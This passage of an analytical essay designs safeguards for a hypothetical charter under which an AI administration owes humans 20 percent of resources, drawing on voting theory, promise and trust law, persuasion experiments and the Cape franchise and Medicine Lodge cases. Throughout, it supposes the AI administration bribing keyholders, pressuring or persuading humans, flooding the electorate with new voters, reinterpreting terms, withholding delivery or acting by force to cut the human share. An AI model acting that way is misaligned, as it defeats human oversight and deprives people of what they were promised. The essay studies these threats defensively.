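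Acemoglu and colleagues apply the theory to Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, where between 61 and 72 percent of voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president. In a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, poorer people and supporters of redistribution were more inclined to let the president close congress where the rich seemed to have more political control. This fits the theory, but as the researchers acknowledge, the three presidents never argued that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. Their supporters may have approved the constitutions simply because they liked the presidents.

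For the 20 percent promise, this suggests giving keyholders something to lose. Suppose each holds a post worth 15 units, which ends if the promise does. Under 5-of-5, the administration must now compensate each keyholder for a loss of 25, so paying each one 26 raises the total price from 55 to 130. Under 3-of-5, the price stays near zero, because a keyholder whose vote isn't decisive loses its post whichever way it votes. The earlier, longer version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) also concludes that higher pay might not prevent the capture of a committee. The posts would help under 3-of-5 if the keyholders that had consented were the only ones to lose them. In either case, someone other than the administration must provide the pay, or it becomes another means of pressure.

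### When being decisive is evidence

Even keyholders that nobody has bribed or threatened may vote differently under different rules. Suppose all five want what is best for the humans but are unsure what that is. The administration says its power plants are failing and a cut would prevent a collapse. Before any inquiry, the cut is as likely to be justified as not. Each keyholder makes its own inquiry, which gives the right answer with probability 0.8. Each wants the cut to pass if the cut is more likely than not to be justified.

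Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed this problem for juries. Under 5-of-5, the vote of a keyholder whose inquiry went against the cut matters only if the other four consent. If each of those four votes on its own inquiry, four inquiries favour the cut and one opposes it, so the probability that the cut is justified is 98.5 percent. The keyholder should therefore consent despite its own evidence.

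But every doubtful keyholder can reason this way, and if they all do, four consents no longer show that four inquiries favoured the cut. The keyholders reach an equilibrium when the others' consents exactly balance a doubtful keyholder's own contrary evidence. With these numbers, doubtful keyholders then consent about 56 percent of the time. This problem does not arise under 3-of-5, because a vote is decisive only when two others consent and two refuse. Those votes cancel out, so the keyholder should follow its own inquiry.

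| Rule and behaviour | Unjustified cut passes | Justified cut fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, following own inquiry | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5-of-5, following own inquiry | 0.03% | 67% |
| 5-of-5, allowing for what a decisive vote implies | 11% | 37% |

Multiplying the five error rates gives the 0.03 percent in the second row. If the keyholders reason strategically, that figure understates the risk by a factor of more than 300, and unanimity does worse than 3-of-5 on both kinds of error. Adding keyholders does not help. With ten, an unjustified cut passes about 13 percent of the time, which illustrates Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often.

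An unjustified cut is less likely to pass if keyholders demand more certainty. If each consents only when it is at least 90 percent sure the cut is justified, an unjustified cut passes 0.5 percent of the time. If each demands more than 98.5 percent certainty, a keyholder whose own inquiry is unfavourable refuses even when the other four inquiries are favourable, and the risk falls to 0.03 percent. However, about two-thirds of justified cuts then fail. Humans may accept that if an unjustified cut would harm them much more than a delay would.

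### Does discussion solve the problem?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out the deliberation that real jurors go through before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model. It identifies conditions under which jurors do best by voting sincerely, and shows that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

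If the five keyholders share their findings honestly before voting, they all have the same evidence and aim, so they vote alike. An unjustified cut then passes only if at least three inquiries were wrong, which happens 5.8 percent of the time under either rule. Discussion therefore removes the disadvantage of 5-of-5, although with this standard of proof it removes the advantage as well.

Laboratory results partly support both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made a jury-like decision. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the theory predicted the groups' decisions less well than individuals' votes. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, summarise that experiment and a later one as showing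 that discussion or a trial vote largely closed the gap between the two rules. But Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

Honest discussion is harder when keyholders have private reasons to vote one way. Suppose each keyholder gains public credit by refusing any cut, even a necessary one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a keyholder would like three others to approve the necessary cut while it refuses and gets the credit. It may therefore exaggerate the evidence for the cut and then vote against it. This strategy fails under a 5-of-5 rule because the cut needs that keyholder's consent too.

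Breitmoser and Valasek tested this idea in the laboratory. Under majority rule, between 20 and 26 percent of participants misreported their evidence and left others to cast the less rewarding vote. Under unanimity, the estimated share was zero. Groups also made better decisions under unanimity, a result that Breitmoser and Valasek believe no earlier experiment had found.

Their argument applies when the private reward is for refusing. If the reward is for consenting, a unanimity rule leaves each keyholder tempted to consent and rely on someone else to refuse. Suppose the administration gives each of five keyholders 2 units for consenting, and each would still lose 10 from revocation. If they all consent with the same probability p, they are indifferent between consenting and refusing when 10p⁴ = 2, which makes p about 0.67. All five then consent 13 percent of the time. With ten keyholders,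 all of them consent 17 percent of the time, because each has more colleagues to rely on. The administration needs at least 55 units to be sure of success, but it can buy a chance of success for much less.

The keyholders could solve this by agreeing in advance which of them will refuse. That keyholder knows that nobody else will block the revocation, so it is worth giving up 2 units to avoid losing 10. The other four can then take the administration's money without doing harm.

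### Sharing the blame

People may also find it easier to do wrong when others must agree. For *Moral Transgressions by Groups* (2020), Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser recruited 4,680 people online and put them in groups of three. Each group voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for Make-A-Wish, a charity for critically ill children. Depending on the group, taking the money required consent from one, two or all three members, and all three then shared it.

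In the simplest version, 120 people voted under each rule without knowing how the others in their group had voted. The second column below gives the share who consented. The last two columns show how often groups would take the money if members' votes were independent, first at the actual consent rates and then as if the rate had stayed at 67 percent.

| Consents needed | Members who consented | Groups taking the money | Groups taking it at a constant 67% |
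|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 49% | 30% |

Individuals became more willing to consent as more consents were required, but the wrongful outcome probably still became rarer. Unanimity protected the charity much less than expected from how people voted when one consent was enough. The rise from 67 to 79 percent was statistically significant, but the rise from 67 to 73 percent was not.

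One possible reason is that people who want the money may hope others will consent so they don't have to. Under a threshold of one, they can refuse with a clear conscience and still be paid if somebody else consents, which is impossible under unanimity. To rule out this explanation, Feess and colleagues asked some participants how they would vote for each possible number of other consents, and counted only the answers for cases where their vote would decide the outcome. The effect became stronger, with consent rising from 49 percent at a threshold of one to 63 percent at two and 78 percent at three.

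Further versions separated two other motives: sharing guilt with the group and liking to go along with it. In one version, random draws replaced the other members' votes, so a participant who consented could no longer share the guilt with them. The share of decisive participants who consented under unanimity fell from 78 to 67 percent. The same version showed the desire to go along with the group. Under majority rule, 44 percent of decisive participants consented when neither of the other members wanted the money, and 67 percent consented when both did. Once Feess and colleagues also held the others' wishes constant, the voting threshold made no significant difference.

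The stakes were tiny, and most of these participants were willing to take the money even when one consent was enough. A keyholder that nearly always refuses might respond differently. In a pilot study in which people could gain by lying, 14 percent lied when one consent was enough, compared with about 27 percent under either higher threshold.

### What carries over to AIs

Dal Bó's result applies to any keyholder, human or AI, that weighs payments against outcomes and takes the others' votes as given. A more calculating keyholder is more likely to accept the offer. An AI trained never to accept payment for its consent would not fit the model, but humans would have to verify that the training had worked.

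The rule also gives a keyholder reason to discount its own doubts, but only if it asks when its vote would matter. A developer could train an AI keyholder to ignore that question and vote on its own evidence. The charter could support this by requiring each keyholder to record its findings, and the vote they imply, before it learns what the others have found. The keyholders could then confer, but any that changed its vote would have to explain why. Conferring would, however, give keyholders that wanted to collude a way to communicate.

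Guilt and the wish to fit in are human motives, and experiments on people cannot show whether AIs behave as if they had them. Language models learn from human writing and may imitate both motives, so a certifier should test each AI keyholder under the voting threshold it will face. The experimental findings apply more directly to the court and the assembly, which are made up of people.

### Unanimity or a lower threshold

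A stricter voting rule could make keyholders less careful about consenting, and if they became careless enough, it would do more harm than good. Suppose each of five keyholders wrongly consents 10 percent of the time when three must agree. If all five had to agree, each would have to wrongly consent 39 percent of the time before the group wrongly consented as often as it did under the 3-of-5 rule.

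In the charity experiment, consent rose from 73 percent at a threshold of two to 79 percent under unanimity, well short of the 94 percent needed to cancel the benefit. In the example based on Feddersen and Pesendorfer, the chance that a keyholder consents to an unjustified cut rises from 20 to 64 percent, past the break-even point of 57. Discounting one's own evidence is therefore a more serious objection to unanimity than sharing the blame, but it is easier to correct by instructing the keyholders properly.

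The risk of capture is a stronger reason to require unanimity for cuts to the human share, because any lower threshold lets the administration make its nearly free offer. Deadlock is a weak objection here, because it leaves the 20 percent share in force. If the charter uses a 4-of-5 rule instead, perhaps to allow for a lost key, it should at least penalize each keyholder for wrongful consent, even when that consent wasn't decisive.

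## Giving the humans concerned a veto

Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other keyholders can cut the human share even if the human assembly refuses. Ordinarily, only the person who was promised something can waive the promise. If Ann promises Ben a lift home, Ben can let her off, but his neighbours cannot, even if they all agree. Applied to the 20 percent promise, this principle would make the humans' consent necessary for any cut.

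### To whom does the administration owe the 20 percent?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1955 that the promisee, the person who receives a promise, gains a temporary authority over what the promiser does. T. M. Scanlon instead bases promises on the expectations they create, but he also holds that the promiser must keep the promise unless the promisee consents otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008).

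Contract law fits this picture less well. Sakharova (2024) argues in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations* that a promisee cannot simply waive the other side's duty. In English law, a release generally binds her only if she gets something in return or makes it in a deed, a formal signed document. A similar formality would protect the humans from losing their share through a careless remark.

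If third parties can cancel a promise, it is less clear that the promiser owes it to the beneficiary at all. *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan, 2005) compares the will theory and the interest theory of whom a duty is owed to. On the will theory, you owe a duty to whoever controls it. Full control means being able to waive the duty, enforce it after a breach, and waive compensation. On the interest theory, you owe the duty to the person it is meant to benefit. If you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100, the will theory implies that you owe this to your brother. The interest theory implies that you also owe it to your sister, but if she will spend the money on her child, the theory has trouble explaining why you don't owe it to the child too.

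If only the other keyholders can waive or enforce the 20 percent promise, the humans are in the sister's position and, on the will theory, have no claim of their own. On the interest theory, they can have one, just as a patient in a coma keeps her rights even when someone else has to exercise them for her. The administration can still owe the promise to the humans if the keyholders act as their guardians and may cancel it only for the humans' good. If the keyholders may cancel it for their own advantage, the humans have the promise only for as long as the keyholders allow it.

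### Contracts and trusts

American contract law often lets two parties who agreed to benefit a third cancel that benefit. Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, covers such agreements. According to *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, a textbook chapter, the two parties can change or cancel the benefit unless the contract forbids it. They lose this power once the beneficiary sues on the promise, relies on it to the beneficiary's own detriment, or agrees to it at either party's request. In Illinois, the beneficiary's right used to become fixed immediately. A court there adopted section 311 in 1997 because it thought the old rule restricted freedom of contract, according to Casebriefs, a collection of case summaries.

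Humans who had lived on their 20 percent for years would clearly have relied on it. In the first weeks they might not have, so they should formally accept the promise on the first day or insist on a clause that requires their consent to any change. A clause that lets other keyholders cancel the promise would keep the humans from gaining a fixed right to it. Beneficiaries of standard insurance policies, for example, never gain such a right because the policyholder can name someone else.

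Trust law gives beneficiaries more control. In a trust, trustees hold property for the beneficiaries on terms set by its creator, the settlor. In *Saunders v Vautier*, an English case of 1841, the court let a man take his inheritance at 21, although the will had held it back until he was 25. Under the rule named after the case, adult beneficiaries of sound mind who are together entitled to the whole property can end the trust if they all agree. A paper from the Alberta Law Reform Institute (2023) explains that the settlor and trustees cannot stop them. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Termination of a trust by beneficiaries* specifies that everyone who benefits or might benefit must agree.

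Under the 20 percent promise, nobody should be able to cut the share unless the humans agree, as in a contract whose terms require the beneficiary's consent. The humans should be able to give up the share if they all agree, as in a trust. Grant objects in *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed* that the trust rule lets beneficiaries ignore the settlor's purpose. That objection would be serious if the people who negotiated the promise had wanted to protect humans from their own later mistakes.

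### Minority vetoes in constitutions

Article V of the US Constitution gives each state a veto over losing its equal vote in the Senate. At the convention of 1787, Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three-quarters of the states might do things "fatal to particular States." He proposed protecting each state's equal vote and its internal affairs. James Madison replied that every state would then demand special protections, and Sherman's motion failed by eight votes to three. Gouverneur Morris then proposed protecting the equal vote alone, and nobody objected, as the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* recounts.

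Under this clause, the other 49 states cannot take away Wyoming's equal vote, even if they all agree. Some scholars have suggested that they could first repeal the clause and then reduce Wyoming's vote. Constitution Annotated's *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022), an official commentary, says that this would still violate the text. Congress and the states have never tried it, but this is weak evidence that the clause works, because any constitutional amendment is hard to pass.

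The clause also leaves open three questions that the Heritage Foundation raises: whether a state's legislature could consent on its own, whether the state could later withdraw its consent, and whether an amendment could move the Senate's powers to another body. The charter of the 20 percent promise should answer the same questions about the assembly in advance.

To guarantee the affected people a veto, a rule must count their consent separately rather than just require more votes overall. Maryland's 1776 constitution required more votes for amendments that affected the government of its Eastern Shore, according to Constitution Annotated. But legislators from the rest of the state could supply some of those extra votes.

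Power-sharing constitutions often give communities a veto. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, set up after the 1998 peace agreement, 30 members can sign a "petition of concern" against a proposal. The proposal then needs substantial support from both unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. This stops either community from outvoting the other. But in 2015, when a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, the largest unionist party used a petition to block it. A 2022 reform required petitions to have signatures from at least two parties. A human veto could cause similar trouble if it covered everything the AIs did, so the charter should limit the veto to changes that reduce what humans receive or weaken the rules protecting it.

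### Why the humans should hold a key

If the administration cuts the human share from 20 percent to 12, it saves 8 units a year and humans lose 8. The other keyholders might consent in return for part of the saving. But humans who understand the deal and can refuse it will ask for something they value at more than the 8 units they lose. A bribe large enough to win their consent would therefore compensate them for the loss, and the change would be a release they agreed to instead of a revocation.

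Giving the humans concerned a veto blocks losses while still allowing improvements, such as the switch from electricity to computing power. If the administration proposes a cut and offers nothing in return, the humans refuse, and their refusal alone blocks it because every required party must agree.

The other keyholders protect humans only if their training, values or incentives make them refuse a cut, and all of these are hard to verify. Humans have an obvious reason to refuse, because they would bear the loss. The charter should therefore require the assembly's consent to every cut, even if it lets any three of the other four keyholders give the remaining consents. But this argument assumes that the people who vote are the ones who would lose, and that they can refuse.

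### Who speaks for the humans?

A majority of humans could gain by giving away a minority's share. Suppose ten regions with equal populations each receive 2 of the 20 units. The administration proposes to pay only 13, with 2.1 units for each of six regions and 0.1 for each of the other four. Representatives of the six vote for the deal, and the administration saves 7 units. If nine regions had to agree, it could still save 1 unit by giving those nine 2.1 each and the tenth 0.1. It could save nothing this way only if all ten had to agree.

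Without a unanimity requirement, one person can give up rights that belong to a group. Under older contract law, if a debtor owed money to several people jointly, a release from one of them discharged the debt to all, according to Page's *Release By Joint Promisee*. Courts of equity, which could correct unfair results, would set the release aside if that person had colluded with the debtor to defraud the others. Trust law avoids the problem by requiring every beneficiary to agree, but applying that rule to billions of people would let any one of them hold out.

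A more practical rule would require any cut to fall equally on everyone, so that the six regions could not vote for a loss without sharing it. But people could then not agree to help a flooded region by taking a little from the rest. An equal cut would also hurt some people more than others. People with savings might accept a 12 percent cut in return for cheap space travel, while people without savings could not afford food. Giving each region a separate veto would protect poor regions better, but it would also create more hold-outs.

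Later generations cannot vote. The administration might offer humans 30 units a year for 20 years and nothing after that. People alive today would gain 10 units a year while the payments lasted, and people living after the payments ended would lose 20 a year. By year 30, the total losses would equal the total gains, and the losses would keep growing.

Trust law handles this better than an ordinary election does. Alexi's *The right of a beneficiary to variate or terminate a trust* explains that a court can consent on behalf of children and people not yet born, but only if the change benefits them. However, the law does not protect everyone who might benefit in future. Mishcon de Reya's *Saunders v Vautier, Rusnano and the recent amendment to Article 43* describes the *Rusnano* case, in which an appeal court in Guernsey held that a trust's only existing beneficiary could end it, even though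 its terms allowed others to be added later. The charter should therefore name later generations as beneficiaries and require the court to refuse any deal that leaves them worse off.

Alternatively, each generation could give up only its own payments, with the share returning to 20 percent after, say, 25 years. This would not depend on a court's judgement, but it would prevent people from trading the share for a long-term project that would benefit their descendants more than the share would.

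### Adding new voters

The administration could also change who votes. If 60 of every 100 voters oppose a cut, adding 21 supporters for every 100 existing voters would give the cut a majority. If the law came to treat AIs or digital copies of people as human, the administration might be able to create that many new voters in a day.

The Senate clause offers little protection against a similar change. Maryland refused to ratify the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of the amendment argued that adding so many voters without the state's consent would destroy its autonomy. According to Justia's *Amendment of the Constitution*, they also argued that the state would lose its equal vote in the Senate, because voters it had not authorised would choose its senators. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments.

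Equal votes do not guarantee a constant share of power either. Each of the original thirteen states had two of 26 senators, or about 8 percent, and now has two of 100. Similarly, new members could leave the human share at 20 percent while reducing what each person receives. If the charter is meant to protect individual people, it must also set a minimum payment per person.

Letting the existing electorate veto new members would be the simplest defence, but such a veto would have let men keep women from voting, and it could exclude digital people who deserve a vote as much as anyone. A waiting period would do less harm. New kinds of member could vote on other matters at once but would have to wait 20 years to vote on giving up the share. A patient administration could still flood the electorate, so the waiting period would mainly give humans time to notice and respond.

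### Saying yes under pressure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that nobody really accepts a promise if someone has forced, manipulated or deceived them into it. The same should apply to releasing someone from a promise. People who depend on the AIs for income may find it hard to refuse when the AIs ask to be released.

Suppose humans are asked to accept a cut from 20 percent to 12, and they believe there is a probability p that the administration will break the promise and deliver only 5 percent if they refuse. Their expected share from refusing is 20 − 15p percent, which is less than 12 when p is greater than about 0.53. Humans who think a breach is slightly more likely than not therefore do better by consenting, even if the administration never openly threatens them. The veto protects them only to the extent that they trust somebody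 to enforce the existing terms.

People may also depend on AIs for advice about how to vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AIs can change people's minds, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

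The human persuaders included debating champions and professional canvassers, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The AIs moved people about 13 points further than the control conversations did, which was more than any group of humans managed.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
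| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally answered within a second in nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

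The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false, so voters could not rely on their own judgement to filter out an AI adviser's false claims.

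In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

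These experiments are good evidence that AIs can out-argue skilled people in text, at least among online volunteers talking to strangers, but much weaker evidence that AIs could persuade people to give up lasting income. Participants had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy, and the most they could give away was a £1 bonus. Nobody argued the other side in the same conversation. People facing a permanent loss might pay closer attention, consult friends or refuse to talk.

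If the vote is final, even a temporary change of mind can cause a permanent loss. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. If 70 percent of voters opposed a cut and 48 percent of them switched, only about 36 percent would still oppose it. A real campaign would probably achieve less, but the administration could talk to every voter many times, which the experiments did not test.

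### Safeguards and what they cost

The fading effects are a strong argument for delay. If humans had to approve a cut twice, ten months apart, most of the effect of a single conversation would be gone by the second vote. The administration would presumably campaign again, so the charter would also need to limit campaigning or give opponents equal access to voters. Delay is harmful when a change is urgent. Putting off a repair worth 10 units a year for ten months loses about 8 units, and waiting that long could be disastrous if the power plants really were failing. The temporary emergency cut suggested earlier would cover that case.

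Repeated votes protect humans only if the same proposal has to pass all of them. If the administration can try again every year until it wins, humans have to refuse every time. With a 10 percent chance of success each year, the administration would have a 65 percent chance of winning at least once in ten years. Requiring each proposal to pass two votes, each with an independent 10 percent chance, would reduce this to about 10 percent. Also limiting the administration to one attempt every five years would reduce it to about 2 percent. As with Greece's two votes, the second vote adds less protection if people vote the same way both times. These rules would also delay good proposals that had narrowly failed.

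Independent advice could help voters spot false claims, but they would need to choose and pay their own advisers with money the administration could not withhold. AI advisers could match the administration's speed but might share its AIs' mistakes or collude with them. Human advisers would be slower, though the debaters' results suggest they would still have some influence. Limiting the administration's AIs to human speed might therefore make the contest fairer. But this limit would leave less information for voters who wanted it, and would be hard to enforce if people consulted AIs privately all day.

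The firmest protection would be a right that no vote can waive. Workers in many countries cannot sign away their right to safe conditions, and Sreenivasan notes that people usually see such limits as strengthening a right. The limits protect people who might otherwise consent under pressure. *Promises without release* (Pruss 2015) gives the example of a boss who promises to fire an employee if the employee is late again. The promise would be pointless if the late employee could release the boss from it. A promise meant to protect humans when they are weak could similarly be pointless if they could release the administration from it then.

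However, humans cannot trade a right they cannot waive. If 20 percent of the flow became useless to them, an absolute ban on waivers would stop them from exchanging it for something better. An unamendable floor of 10 percent, like the one considered earlier, would let them bargain with the rest. They would still lose some good deals, but the administration would gain nothing by pressing them to sign away the last 10 percent, because their consent would have no legal effect. To deliver less than 10 percent, the administration would have to break the promise openly or find a way around it.

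## Defeating a promise without revoking it

Suppose the human assembly can veto every cut and never gives in to pressure. Humans can still lose the 20 percent if the administration bypasses the veto by defeating the promise without the consents that revocation requires. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Bypass | What the administration does | Why the assembly's refusal doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
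| Replacing or adding keyholders | It adds members to the assembly until a majority favours the cut | The enlarged assembly consents |
| Reinterpreting the terms | It decides that new power plants are not part of the "resource flow" | The charter still reads 20 percent, so there is nothing to vote on |
| Ceasing to perform | It delivers 12 percent and blames faulty power lines | The assembly can reject a proposal, but it can't generate electricity |
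| Changing the rule by another route | It delivers 20 percent and takes 8 back through a new tax | The charter requires consent to a lower share but not to a tax |
| Acting by force | It occupies the court and cuts off the assembly's power | Nobody can act on the refusal |

Some of these bypasses can be lawful. Governments in South Africa and the United States did not have the consent that a written rule required, but got what they wanted with the approval of their highest courts.

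### The Cape franchise

In Britain's Cape Colony, men of any race could vote if they met property and literacy tests. In the three colonies that joined it in the Union of South Africa in 1910, almost all voters were white. The Union's constitution, the South Africa Act, therefore allowed Parliament to disqualify the Cape's voters because of their race only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all members agreed. Section 152, as Hansard (1909) records it, required the same majority to change the clause that made the country's two official languages equal.

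The British Parliament had to approve the Act, and some of its members doubted the safeguard. Ramsay MacDonald, a future prime minister, called it "no safeguard at all." He calculated that if the other provinces' representatives all wanted to disqualify Black voters, they would need only nine votes from the Cape. He quoted General Jan Smuts, one of the South African negotiators, as saying that perhaps it was "no check at all." Another member, R. W. Essex, proposed that only the Cape's representatives should decide, by a two-thirds majority. Colonel Seely, speaking for the government, called this unreasonable, and Essex withdrew the proposal. Seely had found no precedent for disfranchising a whole race and did not think it could be done.

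Britain also kept a veto, because the governor-general had instructions to refer any such law to London for royal assent. *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 2)*, an early study of Britain's self-governing colonies, notes that a minister, Lord Crewe, had indicated that Britain might refuse. MacDonald predicted that the two-thirds rule would weaken this veto, since Britain would find it harder to reject a law that had met so strict a requirement.

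In 1936 Parliament removed Black voters from the Cape's common roll with the required two-thirds majority. They could now elect only three white members to the lower house, on a separate roll. This was a revocation under the rules. The threshold did not protect Black voters, because enough white members of both houses wanted the change and the voters had no veto.

The National Party came to power in 1948 and wanted to do the same to people of mixed descent, whom South African law called Coloured. The journalist Stanley Uys put the number of affected voters at about 40,000 in *The Senate Farce*. The government lacked a two-thirds majority, so in 1951 it passed the law by simple majorities in each house separately. It argued that the protection had lapsed when Britain gave South Africa full legislative independence. This attempted reinterpretation had some support in a 1937 judgment, in which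 the country's appeal court had declined to question how Parliament passed its laws. In March 1952 the court overruled that judgment and unanimously struck down the new law.

The government then tried to change who interpreted the law. It passed an act turning Parliament into a "High Court" that could overrule the appeal court. The opposition boycotted this body, and the governing party's members voted to restore their own law. The judges struck down the High Court too, because it was only Parliament under another name. Coloured voters took part in the 1953 election as before. The government spent the next two years trying to win over enough opposition members for a two-thirds majority, and failed.

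In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, succeeded by enlarging the Senate and the appeal court. liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)* explains that the constitution did not entrench the size of either, so Parliament could change both by an ordinary majority. The government increased the Senate from 48 members to about 90 and let the largest party in each province take all of that province's seats. This raised the government's share of the votes in a joint sitting from about 60 percent to about 70. The appeal court grew from five judges to eleven.

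In 1956 the joint sitting removed Coloured voters from the common roll and repealed the clause that had protected them. Opponents sued again, arguing that the new Senate was a device to get round the constitution. The appeal court held that Parliament had the power to change the Senate and that its motive was irrelevant. Only Oliver Schreiner dissented, arguing that a Senate created to supply a two-thirds majority was not a house of Parliament in the sense the clause required. Ten of the eleven judges sided with the government, so it would probably have won without the six new seats on the court.

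Schreiner's argument suggests that the 20 percent charter could disregard a consent if somebody changed a keyholder's membership to obtain it. But a court would then have to judge motives, which most judges avoid, and the administration might appoint the judges. A simpler rule would require the same consents for changing a keyholder's size or method of election as for a cut. Replacing a keyholder should already require those consents.

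### The Medicine Lodge Treaty

In 1867 the United States signed a treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche at Medicine Lodge. According to EBSCO, the tribes gave up claims to 90 million acres in exchange for a reservation of 2.9 million, which the Apache later shared. Article 12 gave the beneficiaries themselves a veto, which the Cape's voters lacked. It said that no later agreement to give up any of this land would be valid unless at least three-quarters of the adult men living there signed it.

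In 1892 a federal commission led by David Jerome arrived to buy most of the reservation. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)* describes tribal leaders as determined "not to sell the country." While collecting signatures, Jerome reminded them that Congress had full control of them, which weakened their power to refuse by implying that the government could proceed without their consent.

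The commission collected 456 signatures. The government's agent on the reservation certified that 562 adult men lived there, which meant 81 percent had signed. The statement of facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) casts doubt on that figure. A payment roll drawn up a few months later listed 725 men over 18, of whom 639 were at least 21, so the signatures amounted to 63 percent of the men over 18, or 71 percent of those at least 21. The agent also stood to gain from the agreement, which gave land to him and other "friends of the Indians."

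The tribes soon objected that too few men had signed and that the interpreters had misrepresented the terms. They later alleged in court that the interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre for the surplus land, while the agreement offered roughly 93 cents ($2 million for about 2.15 million acres). In 1899 a council that reported 571 men present, more than had signed, asked Congress not to carry out the agreement.

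The Secretary of the Interior had told the Senate that there were too few signatures by either count, but in 1900 Congress approved the agreement anyway, as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a different reservation, in Idaho. Congress removed the agent's land grant and set aside 480,000 acres for shared grazing, but never asked the tribes to consent to the changed terms.

Lone Wolf, a member of the tribes, sued in June 1901. A lower court refused to halt the plan, and the President opened the land to settlers that August while the appeal was pending. The Supreme Court did not rule until January 1903. By then, even a victory for the tribes would have meant removing settlers who had lived there for 17 months.

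The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that Article 12 could not take away Congress's authority over the tribes, because in an emergency Congress might need to divide the land even if three-quarters of the men refused. The Court did not decide whether enough men had signed, because it thought this made no difference. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to examine its motives.

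The Court regarded the tribes as wards of the government. A guardian sometimes has to act without a ward's consent, but somebody should then check that the guardian is acting for the ward's benefit, and the Court declined to do so. The government argued that nearly all members of the tribes had since accepted individual plots, though Lone Wolf denied accepting one. Accepting a plot is weak evidence of consent, because the alternative may have been to lose the reservation and receive nothing.

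### Who counts, who appoints and who enforces

The South African government remade a voting body and then obtained a genuine two-thirds vote from it. The American government relied on a doubtful count, then went ahead without a valid one. The table compares the two cases and suggests what the 20 percent charter would need.

| Question | Cape franchise | Medicine Lodge | What the charter would need |
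|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted the consents? | Parliament, and the courts could check | A government agent who stood to gain land | A list of voters that humans keep themselves and others can inspect |
| Who appointed the keyholders? | The governing party chose most of the new senators | The tribes' own men held the veto, but the agent decided how many there were | Human control over who sits in the assembly |
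| Who could enforce a refusal? | The courts, while the government accepted their rulings | Nobody, once the Court deferred to Congress | Someone who can stop the administration before it acts |

If the charter gets only the first two right, the humans will have an accurate record of their refusal. The tribes had a similar record in 1899 and still lost their land.

### When a guarantee held

For about five years, the South African constitution protected Coloured voters, who had few seats and little money, against a hostile government. The government openly rejected the court's first ruling but still let them vote in 1953, probably because it needed a valid election. The judges had no army to enforce their ruling, but if the government had defied them, officials registering voters would have had to choose between disobeying their ministers and disobeying the courts. The courts might then have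 invalidated the election in the Cape, and with it the new Parliament, which would have cast doubt on the government's right to govern.

The guarantee of equal status for English and Afrikaans lasted longer. It mattered most to English speakers, whose party was in opposition, and liberalism.co.za reports that they feared it would be removed next. By 1956 the government had the two-thirds majority it needed to abolish the guarantee but left it in place, so the two-thirds requirement cannot explain why it survived.

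A better explanation is that English speakers still had votes, newspapers and a large political party, so attacking their language would have hurt the government politically. The same clause protected Afrikaans, which most of the government's supporters spoke. The government may not have wanted to abolish the guarantee, in which case we can learn little from its survival. English speakers were also much more powerful than the humans in the 20 percent example would be.

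Both guarantees suggest tying the human share to something the administration itself needs. If a single signature covered a register of both the humans' 20 percent and every AI's claim to electricity, the administration could not falsify one entry without casting doubt on the rest. Strijdom's solution shows the limit of this protection, because he needed the approval of Parliament and the courts and kept it by changing who sat in them.

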